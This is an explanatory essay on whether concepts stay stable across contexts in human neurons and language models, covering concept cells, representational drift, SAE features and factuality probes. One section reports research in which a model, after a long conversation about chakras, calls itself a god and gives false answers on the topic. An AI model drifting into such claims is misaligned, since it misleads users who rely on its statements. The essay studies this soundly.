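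Concept cells are also difficult to find under more natural conditions. Gerken and colleagues (2025) recorded from the medial temporal lobe while patients watched an 83-minute film. Few cells had a classic selective response, but the researchers could identify the characters on screen from the activity of the whole population. This favours a distributed code. However, researchers studying concept cells usually search for pictures that the recorded cells respond to. The film's cast wasn't chosen this way, so a cell that stayed silent throughout might have responded to somebody who wasn't in the film.

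Populations of neurons also carry information about similarity. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, recorded 4,917 units in 25 patients who looked at 100 pictures, ten from each of ten categories. Classifiers trained on the neural responses to some of a category's pictures also recognised the category from responses to new ones. Churchland's view predicts this, but the result doesn't show that a concept's position makes it the concept it is, because a brain with a separate assembly of neurons for each thing could also give related things overlapping assemblies.

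### The same person in two stories

A cell that responds to every picture of Jackie Chan might still respond differently to him at a waterfall than at a party. In rats, mice and monkeys, cells in the hippocampus often change their responses when the surroundings or the task change. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested whether human cells do the same by recording 737 units in the hippocampus and amygdala of nine patients.

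For each session, the researchers chose two people, or sometimes two places, and put each into two short stories. In one story, the narrator is travelling at Christmas, visits the Iguazu waterfalls and meets Jackie Chan, who likes the narrator's colourful shirt. Patients learned the four stories, then saw the picture for each story's time and retold the rest aloud. They repeated this 10 to 15 times.

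While the patients were learning the stories, 33 units responded more strongly to one of the two people or places. Only one of the 33 responded differently in the two stories about its preferred person. A typical cell went from about 5 spikes a second to about 25 when the Argentinian television host Diego Topa appeared, whichever story he was in. Of the 22 units that the researchers could also examine during retelling, 16 still distinguished the two people, and none distinguished the stories. Decoders that used all the recorded units gave the same picture:

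| What the decoder had to identify (chance 50%) | Learning | Retelling |
|---|---|---|
| Which person or place | 84% | 75% |
| Which of the two stories | 46% | 45% |

A failure to find a difference may only mean that the test was weak, so Rey and colleagues also tested whether the responses in the two stories were close enough to count as equivalent. In at least 95% of cases they were. Both stories used the same photograph of the person, so a cell that responded only to that photograph would also have seemed constant. The results from retelling largely rule out this explanation, because the patients were then speaking from memory without the picture in front of them.

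The stories changed the setting, but they didn't require the patient to think about different aspects of the person. Casasanto and Lupyan would expect the concept to change most when different information matters. *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this, with recordings from 3,109 units in 16 patients. Each trial began with one of five questions, such as "Bigger?", "Like better?" or "Last seen in real life?". The patient then saw two pictures and chose the one that better answered it. Judging a biscuit's size requires different information from judging how much one likes it.

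Of the 597 units that distinguished between the pictures, 524 (88%) showed no overall effect of the question. One of these fired when a biscuit appeared, whatever the question was. The question did affect the other 73. One of those responded to a hamburger, but more strongly when the question was about when the patient had last seen one. Across the whole sample, 200 units responded to the question, including one that fired for every picture, but only after "Older?". Only 50 units responded to particular combinations of picture and question, such as a train after "Brighter?".

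Rey and colleagues found a lower rate, with only one context-sensitive unit in 33, but the two samples are compatible. If 12% of such units are sensitive to context, a sample of 33 would contain at most one about 8% of the time. The tasks and statistical thresholds also differed. *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations* (Donoghue, Cao and colleagues, 2023) may present a stronger exception, reporting that cells shift what they represent between a spatial task and a memory task.

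Rey's and Bausch's groups both conclude that the human medial temporal lobe mostly represents things and contexts with separate cells, and combines them by activating both sets of cells at once. Written sentences similarly reuse the same word alongside different words. In Smolensky's grid, by contrast, A activates different units as lover and as loved. The 50 combination units resemble his scheme, but they are a small minority. On this evidence, the medial temporal lobe is closer to Fodor's picture than Smolensky's.

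Even so, the whole concept may not stay constant. The patients answered the questions sensibly, so information about size, age and liking must have become active somewhere when they needed it. Rey, Gori and colleagues argue in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* that cells in the medial temporal lobe tend to leave out sensory detail, which the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, must supply for a full memory. A defender of ad hoc concepts could accept a constant group of cells for biscuits but say that the concept is the information those cells help to bring up, which could differ for each question.

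These cells are also not necessary for every use of a concept. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that people who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive images normally. Ruth might therefore use other cells to recognise a dog and these cells to remember where she met it.

### Words whose meaning depends on the sentence

Recordings from another part of the brain, the left prefrontal cortex, seem to support the ad hoc view. In *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024) recorded 287 units there in 13 people who were awake during brain surgery and listened to about 130 sentences each. The researchers sorted the words into nine categories, such as animals, food and actions, and found 48 units that responded selectively to one or more categories. A decoder identified a word's category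 from the activity of these units 36% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

Context affected the cells' responses to words. Some participants also heard the same words in a random order, as in "to pirate with in bike took is one". The researchers scored selectivity from 0, for a unit that responded equally to all categories, to 1, for a unit that responded to only one. In the scrambled speech, average selectivity fell from 0.34 to 0.19 with one type of electrode and from 0.39 to 0.29 with another. Decoding was correct for 26% of words that were predictable from the earlier part of the sentence, compared with 10% of surprising words. The cells' responses to "son" and "sun", which sound the same, differed more than their responses to words like "son" and "dad".

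Jamali and colleagues conclude that the cells represent the meanings of words in a way that depends on context, rather than responding to words as fixed memories. That is a fair description of the responses to words, but it is less clear that any concept changed. "Son" and "sun" express two different concepts, so cells that respond differently to them are responding to the concept, not the sound. The drop for scrambled speech could mean that people don't fully work out what each word means when the speech as a whole makes no sense. Overall firing stayed about the same, which makes simple inattention less likely, but a listener can pay attention to "took" without working out who took what.

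A better test would compare the same word, used in the same sense, in different contexts, such as "dog" in a sentence about hunting and in another about a small flat. But participants heard an average of 1,052 words, of which 459 were different, so a typical word came up only two or three times. The categories were also broad, and a cell that responds to animals in general can't show whether the concept of a dog stays constant.

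Pronouns show how a word's effect on the brain can vary even though the concepts it refers to stay the same. Matthew Self and colleagues found hippocampal cells that responded to a particular noun during reading and became active again at a pronoun that referred to that noun (Neuroscience News, *Hippocampal Cells Track Pronouns to Link Them With People*). The word "she" can therefore activate the same cells as "Ruth" in a passage about Ruth, but different cells in a passage about her sister. Comparing only the responses to "she" would show a heavy dependence on context.

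Other recordings from the hippocampus are a bigger problem for the symbol view. Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues (2025) recorded hundreds of neurons while people listened to speech. In *A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus*, they propose that activity across many neurons represents a word's meaning. Yan and Hayden (2026) write that individual hippocampal neurons respond to many unrelated words. According to an abstract for a talk at the University of Oxford, language models whose word vectors depend on context matched brain activity better than models that give each word a single vector.

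This last comparison has the same ambiguity as the "sun" and "son" result. A model with one vector per word must use the same vector for river banks and savings banks, so it would fit the brain badly even if the brain had a constant code for each concept. Celebrities' names rarely have more than one meaning, which may partly explain why concept cells look so stable.

There is also a proposal that would keep a constant part within a changing response. *Attention is all you need (in the brain)* puts forward the hypothesis that the response to a word in context is a weighted sum of standard responses to that word and its neighbours. For "guide dog", this would give something like

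$$r_{\text{in context}} = w_1\, r_{\text{dog}} + w_2\, r_{\text{guide}}$$

The total pattern would differ between "guide dog" and "stray dog", but "dog" would contribute the same pattern to both, though its weight could differ. If so, the changing responses would support the ad hoc view for the whole pattern and something closer to the symbol view for its parts.

### Cells that change while behaviour stays the same

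All these studies compare responses within a few hours or days. Over longer periods, animals sometimes show representational drift, in which the set of cells that respond to a stimulus or take part in a task gradually changes while the animal's behavior stays the same.

Place cells fire when an animal is in a particular spot. According to *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, place cells in a mouse's hippocampus can drop in and out over several weeks of visits to the same familiar place, so the group of cells that represents the mouse's location gradually changes. If the cells that represent human concepts change in the same way, someone could use largely different cells to think of dogs in March and in June, even if their beliefs about dogs hadn't changed.

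Drift is not universal. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* tracked cells in the first part of the brain to process smells and found that their responses to odours were relatively stable over six months. In people, there is some evidence of change in the insula, a region that responds to taste. *Tastes and retronasal odours evoke a shared flavour-specific neural code* trained classifiers to identify tastes from brain scans, then tested them on scans from the same day or a different day. Accuracy was lower across days, with an estimated effect of 0.12, but the 95% confidence interval (0.004 to 0.24) only just excluded zero. There was no significant drop for odours. Brain scans combine the activity of many cells, so they can't show whether individual cells started or stopped responding.

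One explanation of how behaviour could survive drift is that the relations between patterns stay the same while the cells change. Four invented cells are enough to show the idea:

| | Day 1 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 4, 0) |
| Wolf | (4, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 4, 2) |
| Car | (0, 3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 3) |

The two patterns for a dog have a cosine similarity of 0, but the distances between the patterns for different concepts are the same on both days. The dog is 2 units from the wolf and 5 from the car, and the wolf is about 4.12 from the car. Laakso and Cottrell compare representations by these distances, so by their standard the representation has not changed.

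Some evidence fits this. The olfactory bulb paper mentions reports of brain regions where the population's activity is reliable although single cells drift, but warns that reports about the same region often conflict. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* cites an experiment in which a mouse's codes for two different environments changed together over days and weeks. If both codes shift by the same amount in the same direction, the distance between them stays the same.

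However, a shared change doesn't always preserve distances. If the second cell in the table stops firing after the first day, the dog and the wolf both become (4, 0, 0, 0), and the distance between them falls to zero. A large population could contain enough other cells to make up for the loss, but this would have to be measured. The insula experiment doesn't settle the question, because a classifier can fail on new patterns even when the distances between them are the same as before.

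Part of the drift may also have little to do with what the cells represent. The same paper attributes some of it to changes in the animal's behaviour and state, such as how much it runs or how alert it is. A mouse that is calmer in the third week than in the first could seem to have a new code for a familiar place. The paper also reports similar drift in areas that had no reliable code for the pictures in the experiment.

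The similarity view describes what could persist, but constant distances alone would not explain why the animal still behaves correctly. Suppose another part of the brain makes the animal run away whenever the first and second cells in the table are active together. On day 30 these cells are silent, so the animal would ignore the wolf. An experimenter can compare all the patterns and find their arrangement unchanged, but a cell further along receives only the activity that reaches it at the time. For the animal to keep running from the wolf, either that cell's connections must change along with the drift, or some part of the pattern must stay the same.

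Drift gives less support to the ad hoc view than it might seem to, because Casasanto and Lupyan explain variation by the cue and its context, and drift can continue when both stay much the same. For Fodor, drift would mean that the problem Aydede found in comparing two people also arises within one person. If Ruth's brain used different cells for dogs in March and June, he would need some standard other than physical form for saying that she had used the same symbol both times. Recordings of concept cells can't yet show whether this happens. The electrodes are rarely in place for more than ten days, so it isn't known whether the cell that responded to Halle Berry would have responded to her a year later.

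## Whether a language model's concepts hold still when the context changes

A language model's connections stay the same once training ends, so nothing like representational drift happens while it is in use. If its activation vector for "dog" differs between the first page of a conversation and the tenth, the text in between must have caused the difference. Researchers can therefore change the text and measure how the vector changes.

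A difference in representation between contexts is hard to interpret. Context can select a different concept, as when "bank" follows "river". It can also emphasize a different aspect of the same concept, or change what the model treats as true of it.

### Words with two meanings

Ambiguous words are a useful starting point because here the concept ought to change. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, gave three models pairs of sentences such as "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief". At each layer they measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the two vectors for "bear". They also converted each vector into a prediction of the next word, as the model normally does only after its last layer. To compare the two predictions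 they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\parallel Q)=\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Here $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the probabilities of word $i$ in the two contexts. Identical predictions have a divergence of 0. If two words have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in one context and 0.1 and 0.9 in the other, the divergence is $0.8\times\ln 9\approx 1.76$.

The vectors for an ambiguous word in different sentences were furthest apart in the middle layers. They moved partly back together in the late layers, although the predictions differed most there, and swapping late-layer vectors between sentences still changed the output. Two late-layer vectors for the same word can therefore be similar but have very different effects on the output, so judging by cosine similarity in those layers would overestimate constancy across contexts.

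Some of the example sentences can't test the effect of context, however, because these models process text from left to right, so a word's vector depends only on the text up to that word. In "The bank of the river was muddy", "river" comes too late to affect the vector for "bank". The swapping experiment included pairs like "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", where the two vectors for "bank" must be identical and swapping them can't change anything. The "bear" example avoids this problem because the clue comes before the word, but the reported averages combine both kinds of sentence.

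Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) ran another test using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*. They collected 1,112 pairs of contexts for words like "space", which can mean the region beyond the Earth or a gap between teeth. The word had the same sense in both contexts in half of the pairs, and different senses in the rest. They recorded which SAE feature responded most strongly to the word in each context, mainly in GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model. Ideally, the top feature would change only when the sense did.

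In deeper layers, different senses of a word more often had different top features. But a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could score 100% on this measure by never using the same top feature twice. When the score also counted pairs with the same sense, SAEs with a ReLU did better than two newer designs, JumpReLU and TopK, which engineers had developed to rebuild vectors more accurately from fewer features. So whether a concept seems to change can depend on which SAE a researcher uses.

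SAE features may also not be units of meaning, so a change in the top feature need not mean that one such unit has replaced another. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) argues that SAE features are still far from resembling the parts that make up word meanings. One of its examples is a feature for occurrences of the word "the". An SAE produces a flat list of features with little information about how they are related, which the paper compares to atomism.

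### One word in six prompts

In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) tested how shifting attention between aspects of the same concept, such as a dog's smell and its place in the animal kingdom, affects a model's vectors. They used about 1,000 English words and 23 models from six families. Their neutral prompt was "Thinking of the following concept:" followed by the word. Five other prompts asked for the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes, or general knowledge about it.

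They defined the displacement of a word $w$ as its vector in one of these framings, $\tau$, minus its vector in the neutral prompt, $\tau_0$:

$$\phi(w,\tau)=r(w,\tau)-r(w,\tau_0)$$

If "dog" has the vector (5, 0) in the neutral prompt and (5, 3) in the prompt about feelings, its displacement is (0, 3). If every word had moved by the same amount in the same direction, subtracting a single "feelings" vector would recover the neutral representations.

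Each framing moved the words in a broadly common direction, but each word also had a large movement of its own. Hu and colleagues found that the typical displacement was roughly 38° to 50° from the average direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions would be about 90° apart. A displacement has 79% of its length along the average direction at 38°, and 64% at 50°. In the four models for which they report the figure, the leading direction of variation accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation in the displacements' directions around the average. That figure leaves out any movement the words had in common. The common movement may come partly from the wording of the prompt, which was the same for every word.

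The movements of concrete words scattered less around the average direction than those of abstract words, with correlations between −0.21 and −0.41. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved shorter distances, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.32. These effects are modest, since even the strongest correlation, −0.41, accounts for only about 17% of the variation.

Hu and colleagues present their results as evidence against the view that a concept is a fixed vector. They are right if the vector is the whole list of activations. The results are less of a problem for the view that each concept has a direction, because "dog" at (5, 0) and at (5, 3) has the same score on the direction (1, 0). Measuring total displacement can't show whether a concept's representation in the models has a constant part like this.

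The prompts are also artificial. Few people would write "Thinking of the sensory and perceptual properties of dog", and the model doesn't have to use those properties for anything. The patients who judged a biscuit's size, or how much they liked it, at least had to use the relevant information.

### The same movements in different models

How words moved in one model helped to predict how they moved in another. Hu and colleagues set aside a fifth of the words and estimated each one's movement in the second model by averaging the movements of the remaining words there, giving more weight to those that had moved similarly to it in the first model.

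For example, suppose that in the first model "dog" moves much as "wolf" does (a cosine similarity of 0.9) and not much like "car" (0.1). If the second model moves "wolf" by (2, 0) and "car" by (0, 2), the prediction for "dog" in the second model is

$$\frac{0.9\times(2,0)+0.1\times(0,2)}{0.9+0.1}=(1.8,\ 0.2)$$

With Qwen2.5-7B as the first model, this method worked better than chance for Llama, Ministral and Gemma models of similar size. It predicted which words would move furthest and the direction in which each would differ from the average. Predictions with shuffled weights were close to useless, so the shift shared by all the words can't explain the result.

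Hu and colleagues also compared the words' positions using CKA, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and serves the same purpose as Laakso and Cottrell's correlation. For about 300 words in matching prompts, most pairs of models scored above 0.7 at corresponding depths. The same was true in ordinary prose, when the researchers gave each model 100 Wikipedia passages for each of 40 words and compared how each word's vectors varied from passage to passage. In the prompt experiment, scores were lower when the researchers scrambled the contexts or compared the models with older systems that give each word one fixed vector.

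Models that scored higher on a broad test of knowledge had movements more like those of Qwen2.5-32B, the best-performing model in the study. This similarity had a correlation of 0.78 with test scores, while its correlation with model size was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Hu and colleagues caution that better training data might explain both the higher scores and the similarity.

They propose that concepts are stable because their relations to one another stay consistent, and flexible because context moves each concept in its own way. Churchland would welcome the first claim, but their main comparisons give different models the same prompt, which doesn't show whether the relations stay the same when the prompt changes. For example, a prompt about feelings could move "dog" closer to "cat" and further from "wolf" in two models. The relations would then match across models but change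 with the prompt. If context moves "dog" and "wolf" differently, the distance between them will generally change.

### Giving familiar words new relations

A prompt can also give words relations unconnected to their ordinary meanings. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a grid. They moved repeatedly from one square to a neighbouring one, listing the word on each, and gave the resulting long list to Llama 3.1 8B. The model had never encountered the grid, so to predict the next word it had to infer from the list which words were neighbours.

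The researchers averaged each word's recent vectors and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. As the list got longer, the plot came to look like the grid. In another test, they arranged words in a ring, with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. The two words were still close together in the plot at layer 6 but on opposite sides by about layer 26.

To measure the change without relying on plots, Park and colleagues calculated the Dirichlet energy:

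$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

$A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$. The energy falls as the vectors of neighbouring words move closer together. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly. The energy would be 0 if all the vectors collapsed to one point, but rescaling them to rule this out gave similar but noisier results.

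If a concept is a position among other concepts, the prompt seems to have changed the concept of an apple. But it may have added new relations without erasing the old ones, as happened when Park and colleagues put the days of the week in a new order around a ring. The model learned to follow the new order, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth directions of greatest variation, while the familiar weekly circle remained in the first two. The fruit-related part of the vector for "apple" may also remain, since a plot of two directions can't show that it has gone.

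A simpler process might also produce part of the effect. Neighbours on the grid often follow many of the same recent words. A model that mixes recent words into each new vector would therefore bring neighbours' vectors closer together, even if it didn't use a map of the grid.

To test whether models can use the new arrangement, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, repeated the experiment with four other open models and then gave them tasks that depended on the grid. They call a representation "inert" in a context if one can read information from it but it has no causal effect on the model's response.

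The models usually chose a valid next word when they only had to continue the list. They struggled when the list was in the user's message and a few formatting markers came before the answer, even though their vectors reflected the grid just as well. In a harder task, the models saw examples of a rule, such as "move two squares down", and had to apply it to a new word. Accuracy reached about 40% on a four-by-four grid. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so the rule was not the main difficulty. Larger reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better when the words were in a line but failed on grids.

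The prompt gave "apple" a place in a pattern that the open models could continue but could hardly reason with, though newer models may well do better. If a concept's role is part of what makes it that concept, the prompt changed the concept of an apple much less than the plots suggest.

### Tools that treat every position alike

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can also give a misleading impression of change. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, point out that an SAE analyses the vector at each position in a text separately. Its training objective treats the active features at one position as independent of those at any other, and the number of features needed as roughly constant throughout the text.

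Real activations fit neither assumption. The vectors varied in more dimensions later in a text than earlier, which suggests that the model was representing more at once. Combinations of the previous 500 vectors could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one.

Suppose an SAE can use only two features at a time. Early in a story, the vector contains "dog" at strength 3 and "park" at strength 2, and the SAE activates both features. Later, the vector contains "dog" at 3, "storm" at 4 and "argument" at 5. The SAE now activates only the storm and argument features, and the dog feature drops to 0. A researcher might conclude that the model had stopped representing the dog, although the dog's contribution to the vector had not changed.

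Lubana and colleagues propose dividing each vector into two parts:

$$x_t=x_{p,t}+x_{n,t}$$

The first part, $x_{p,t}$, is what can be predicted from the earlier text, and $x_{n,t}$ is what is new at position $t$. In stories, the predictable part stayed similar throughout an event and changed when the next event began. Ordinary SAE features mostly followed individual words. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, grouping the words by their predictable parts gave the correct reading, while grouping them by SAE features gave the misleading one.

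The researchers also repeated the graph task with nine words and replaced the current word's predictable part with another word's. For four of the nine words, the model's next prediction changed as the graph required. None of the other methods they tried allowed such edits. The predictable part therefore seems to have some influence on what the model does, at least when it only has to continue the list.

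The division into predictable and new parts separates old information from new, and a concept can be either. After several paragraphs about dogs, much of what "dog" contributes is predictable, so it would move from the new part to the predictable part. The new part therefore can't be treated as the constant concept, or the predictable part as the context.

### Facts that change sides

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, report a more surprising change. They trained a probe for factuality on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, using yes/no questions with known answers. For each question, they supplied both "Yes" and "No" as the model's reply and recorded its activation vector as it processed that word. The probe learned a direction that separated correct replies from incorrect ones. To summarise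 how well it did so on a set of questions, they calculated a margin:

$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\left[\phi(q_i,a_i^+)-\phi(q_i,a_i^-)\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^+$ is the correct answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^-$ is the incorrect one. Suppose the question is whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, the question adds −3, because the probe now classifies the wrong answer as factual.

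A game of "opposite day" reversed the first version of the probe. The user told the model to give the opposite of every real answer, and two examples followed. The probe then scored incorrect answers to new questions higher than correct ones. A probe for ethics reversed in the same way. An obvious explanation is that the probes had learned which answer the assistant was supposed to give, which in ordinary conversation is nearly always the true or ethical one.

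Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new factuality probe on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts. A direction for the expected answer wouldn't be enough on its own, because the expected answer is true in ordinary prompts and false on opposite day. The new probe had to rely on something that kept the same relation to truth in both.

The researchers then replayed two existing conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a model discussed its own consciousness, and in the other, it praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended by describing itself as a god. The probe still separated true from false answers to general science questions, but it reversed on questions about the conversation's topic. The reversal appeared in nearly all the layers where the probe worked, starting about a third of the way through the model. A conversation about consciousness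 that Gemma produced itself had a similar effect.

The effect varied with the prompt and the size of the model. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the scores shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the scores, and one about a conscious language model changed them somewhat more. When the researchers extended the chakras conversation with an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the scores moved part of the way back. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed a weaker reversal, and the 4-billion version showed little change.

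The probe scores don't show which answer the model would have given, because the researchers supplied both answers. They measured the accuracy of the model's own choices separately:

| Questions | Empty prompt | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
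| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

When the model plays opposite day, its low accuracy means it is following instructions, which is why the researchers wanted a probe that ignored the game. After the conversation about chakras, the model got every question on the topic wrong, and the probe's margin was also negative. The conversation about consciousness is harder to interpret, because the model still gave the supposedly correct answer more than a third of the time and people disagree about some of those answers.

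Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering the model, which means adding a direction to its activations to change what it does. They couldn't use the factuality probe for this because it read vectors after the answer had appeared. Instead, they found a direction in the activations just before the answer that predicted whether the correct reply was "Yes". In an empty prompt, adding this direction made the model more likely to say yes. After the chakras conversation, adding it made the model more likely to say no to questions about chakras. The consciousness conversation produced no such reversal.

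### Did the concept change?

The results on the general questions are strong evidence that the model's concept of truth didn't change and that the direction still stood for it at the end of the chakras conversation. If the direction had reversed its meaning, the claim that sound travels through a vacuum should have moved to the factual side, and it didn't. The model's concept of truth could have changed for chakras alone, but that would be hard to distinguish from a change in what the model treats as true about chakras.

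The second reading is that the concept stayed the same and the model's verdict or role changed. Omar is wrong about hyenas, but he still has the concept of a dog, and a debater who switches sides doesn't acquire a new concept of truth. Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation, which fits the swings during the argument, the partial recovery after the self-criticism and the weak effect of stories. The steering result is harder to explain this way, because a push towards "true" should have the same effect whatever the role. But the steering used a different direction at a different position, so the result isn't decisive.

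Another possibility is that the probe learned what the current speaker appears to believe rather than what is true. Training on opposite day excluded one alternative but not this one, because the assistant says false things on opposite day without appearing to believe them. This explanation fits all the main probe results. In the chakras conversation, the assistant appears to believe what it says about chakras, but its apparent beliefs about sound are unchanged. Each side in the argument seems to believe its own case, and a storyteller doesn't usually believe the story. In an empty prompt, apparent belief would be nearly impossible to tell apart from truth, because the assistant's apparent beliefs are mostly true.

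The role-play reading predicts much the same scores. To tell the two readings apart, researchers could test whether the model also has a representation of truth that doesn't depend on the speaker. They could train a probe on many characters with different false beliefs, then test it on new characters and new topics. If this probe still identified the true answers after the chakras conversation, the original probe had missed information that was present. If it failed, the information might be absent, or the model might represent it in a way that a linear probe can't detect.

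To test whether the model uses what a probe finds, researchers could shift the model's activations along the probe's direction just before it answers, once at the start of the conversation and once at the end. The shift would move a claim about chakras across the probe's boundary between true and false, and the researchers would ask several questions that depend on the claim. The correct answer should be "yes" for some questions and "no" for others, so that a general bias towards one word isn't mistaken for a change of verdict. Some questions should ask about the claim's consequences, such as whether a patient with a broken arm needs a doctor.

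| Effect at the start | Effect at the end | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All the answers change to fit the new verdict | The same | The concept held, and the verdict or role had changed |
| All the answers change to fit the new verdict | No effect, or the wrong one | The direction no longer carries the concept |
| The answers don't change to fit | Any | The probe never tracked the concept |

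After the middle result, researchers would need to search for another direction that did the same job at the end of the conversation. If they found one, the concept would have kept its role but be represented by a different direction, much as drift might move a memory from some cells to others. If a thorough search found none, it would be reasonable to say that the concept itself had changed.

Researchers could run the same test on dogs by replacing the direction for "dog" with the one for "cat", as Gurnee and colleagues replaced France with China. They could do this at the start and end of a long conversation, each time asking the model what sound the animal makes, what its young are called and which wild species it comes from. If all three answers changed to fit a cat both times, the direction would still have the same effect on those answers, however much the rest of the vector had changed.

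## Whether repeated analysis finds the same features

A researcher who wants to replace "dog" with "cat" inside a model needs a direction for each concept. These directions can be features found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but those features come from one training run, which started from random numbers. If the features are the model's own concepts, a second SAE trained on the same activations from a different seed should find them too. The language model doesn't change between runs, so any difference in the features must come from the SAEs.

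Several groups have tested whether repeated analysis finds the same features since 2025. Their best-known results seem to disagree. About 30% of features reappeared in one study and about 75% in another.

### How to match features from two runs

SAE features have no natural order, so researchers match features from two runs by the cosine similarity of their directions. These directions are comparable because both SAEs analyse the same layer of the same network.

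There are two common ways to match. In many-to-one matching, each feature from the first run takes the most similar feature in the second, even if another feature has already taken it. In one-to-one matching, each feature in the second run can have only one partner, and a procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Here are some invented similarities:

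| | Feature X in second run | Feature Y in second run |
|---|---|---|
| Terrier feature in first run | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Dog feature in first run | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Many-to-one matching pairs both features with X, and both count as found if the threshold is 0.7. One-to-one matching can pair terrier with X and dog with Y, for a total similarity of 1.0, or terrier with Y and dog with X, for a total of 1.1. The algorithm chooses the pairing with the higher total, so the terrier feature is matched to Y with a similarity of only 0.3 and counts as missing.

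In practice the choice of matching method seems to matter little, because most features' nearest neighbours are also their one-to-one partners. The threshold matters more. Many studies use a cosine similarity of 0.7, far above the roughly 0.04 typical of two random directions in a layer with 768 units. But two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are still far from identical, because a vector of length 1 that extends 0.7 along the original also extends $\sqrt{1-0.7^2}\approx 0.71$ at right angles to it.

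### Two seeds, then nine

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) set a strict standard for counting a feature as shared. They matched features twice, first by the encoder's weights, which determine when a feature is active, and then by the decoder's directions. A shared feature had to have the same partner both times, with both similarities at least 0.7.

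They first trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on Pythia 160M, a small research model, using the same text in the same order. Only 42% of the features met the standard. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. In further tests on small models, larger dictionaries had less overlap between seeds and longer training produced more. (A dictionary is an SAE's whole set of features.)

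Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the features in a given run had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. If every feature had the same 58% chance of being absent from each other run, only $0.58^8\approx 1\%$ would have been absent from all eight. So features must differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear.

Some of the features that didn't reappear were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted well where it would be active. Its partner in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters embedded in longer words. A researcher with only the second SAE would have had no reason to suspect the first feature existed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activation space, but not a complete list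 of the features the model "truly" uses.

### Features that split, merge or go silent

The size of the dictionary also affects which features an SAE finds. A feature for mathematics in a small dictionary may split into separate features for algebra and geometry in a larger one. If splitting were the only change, we could think of the larger dictionary as a more detailed version of the smaller one.

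Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found other differences between sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of different sizes. They added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. If the rebuilt vectors became more accurate, the smaller SAE had been missing information. If they became less accurate, the added feature duplicated information the smaller SAE already covered. For GPT-2 small, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

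Features can also merge as the dictionary grows. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn one feature for each and represent a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". An SAE with nine features could instead learn one for each combination and represent the blue square with a single feature. The sparsity penalty favours the nine features because fewer are active at once, even though "blue" and "square" no longer have their own. Leask and colleagues found signs of this when they trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a large one. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. It accounted for only 55% of the variation in the feature directions, so its breakdowns are far from exact.

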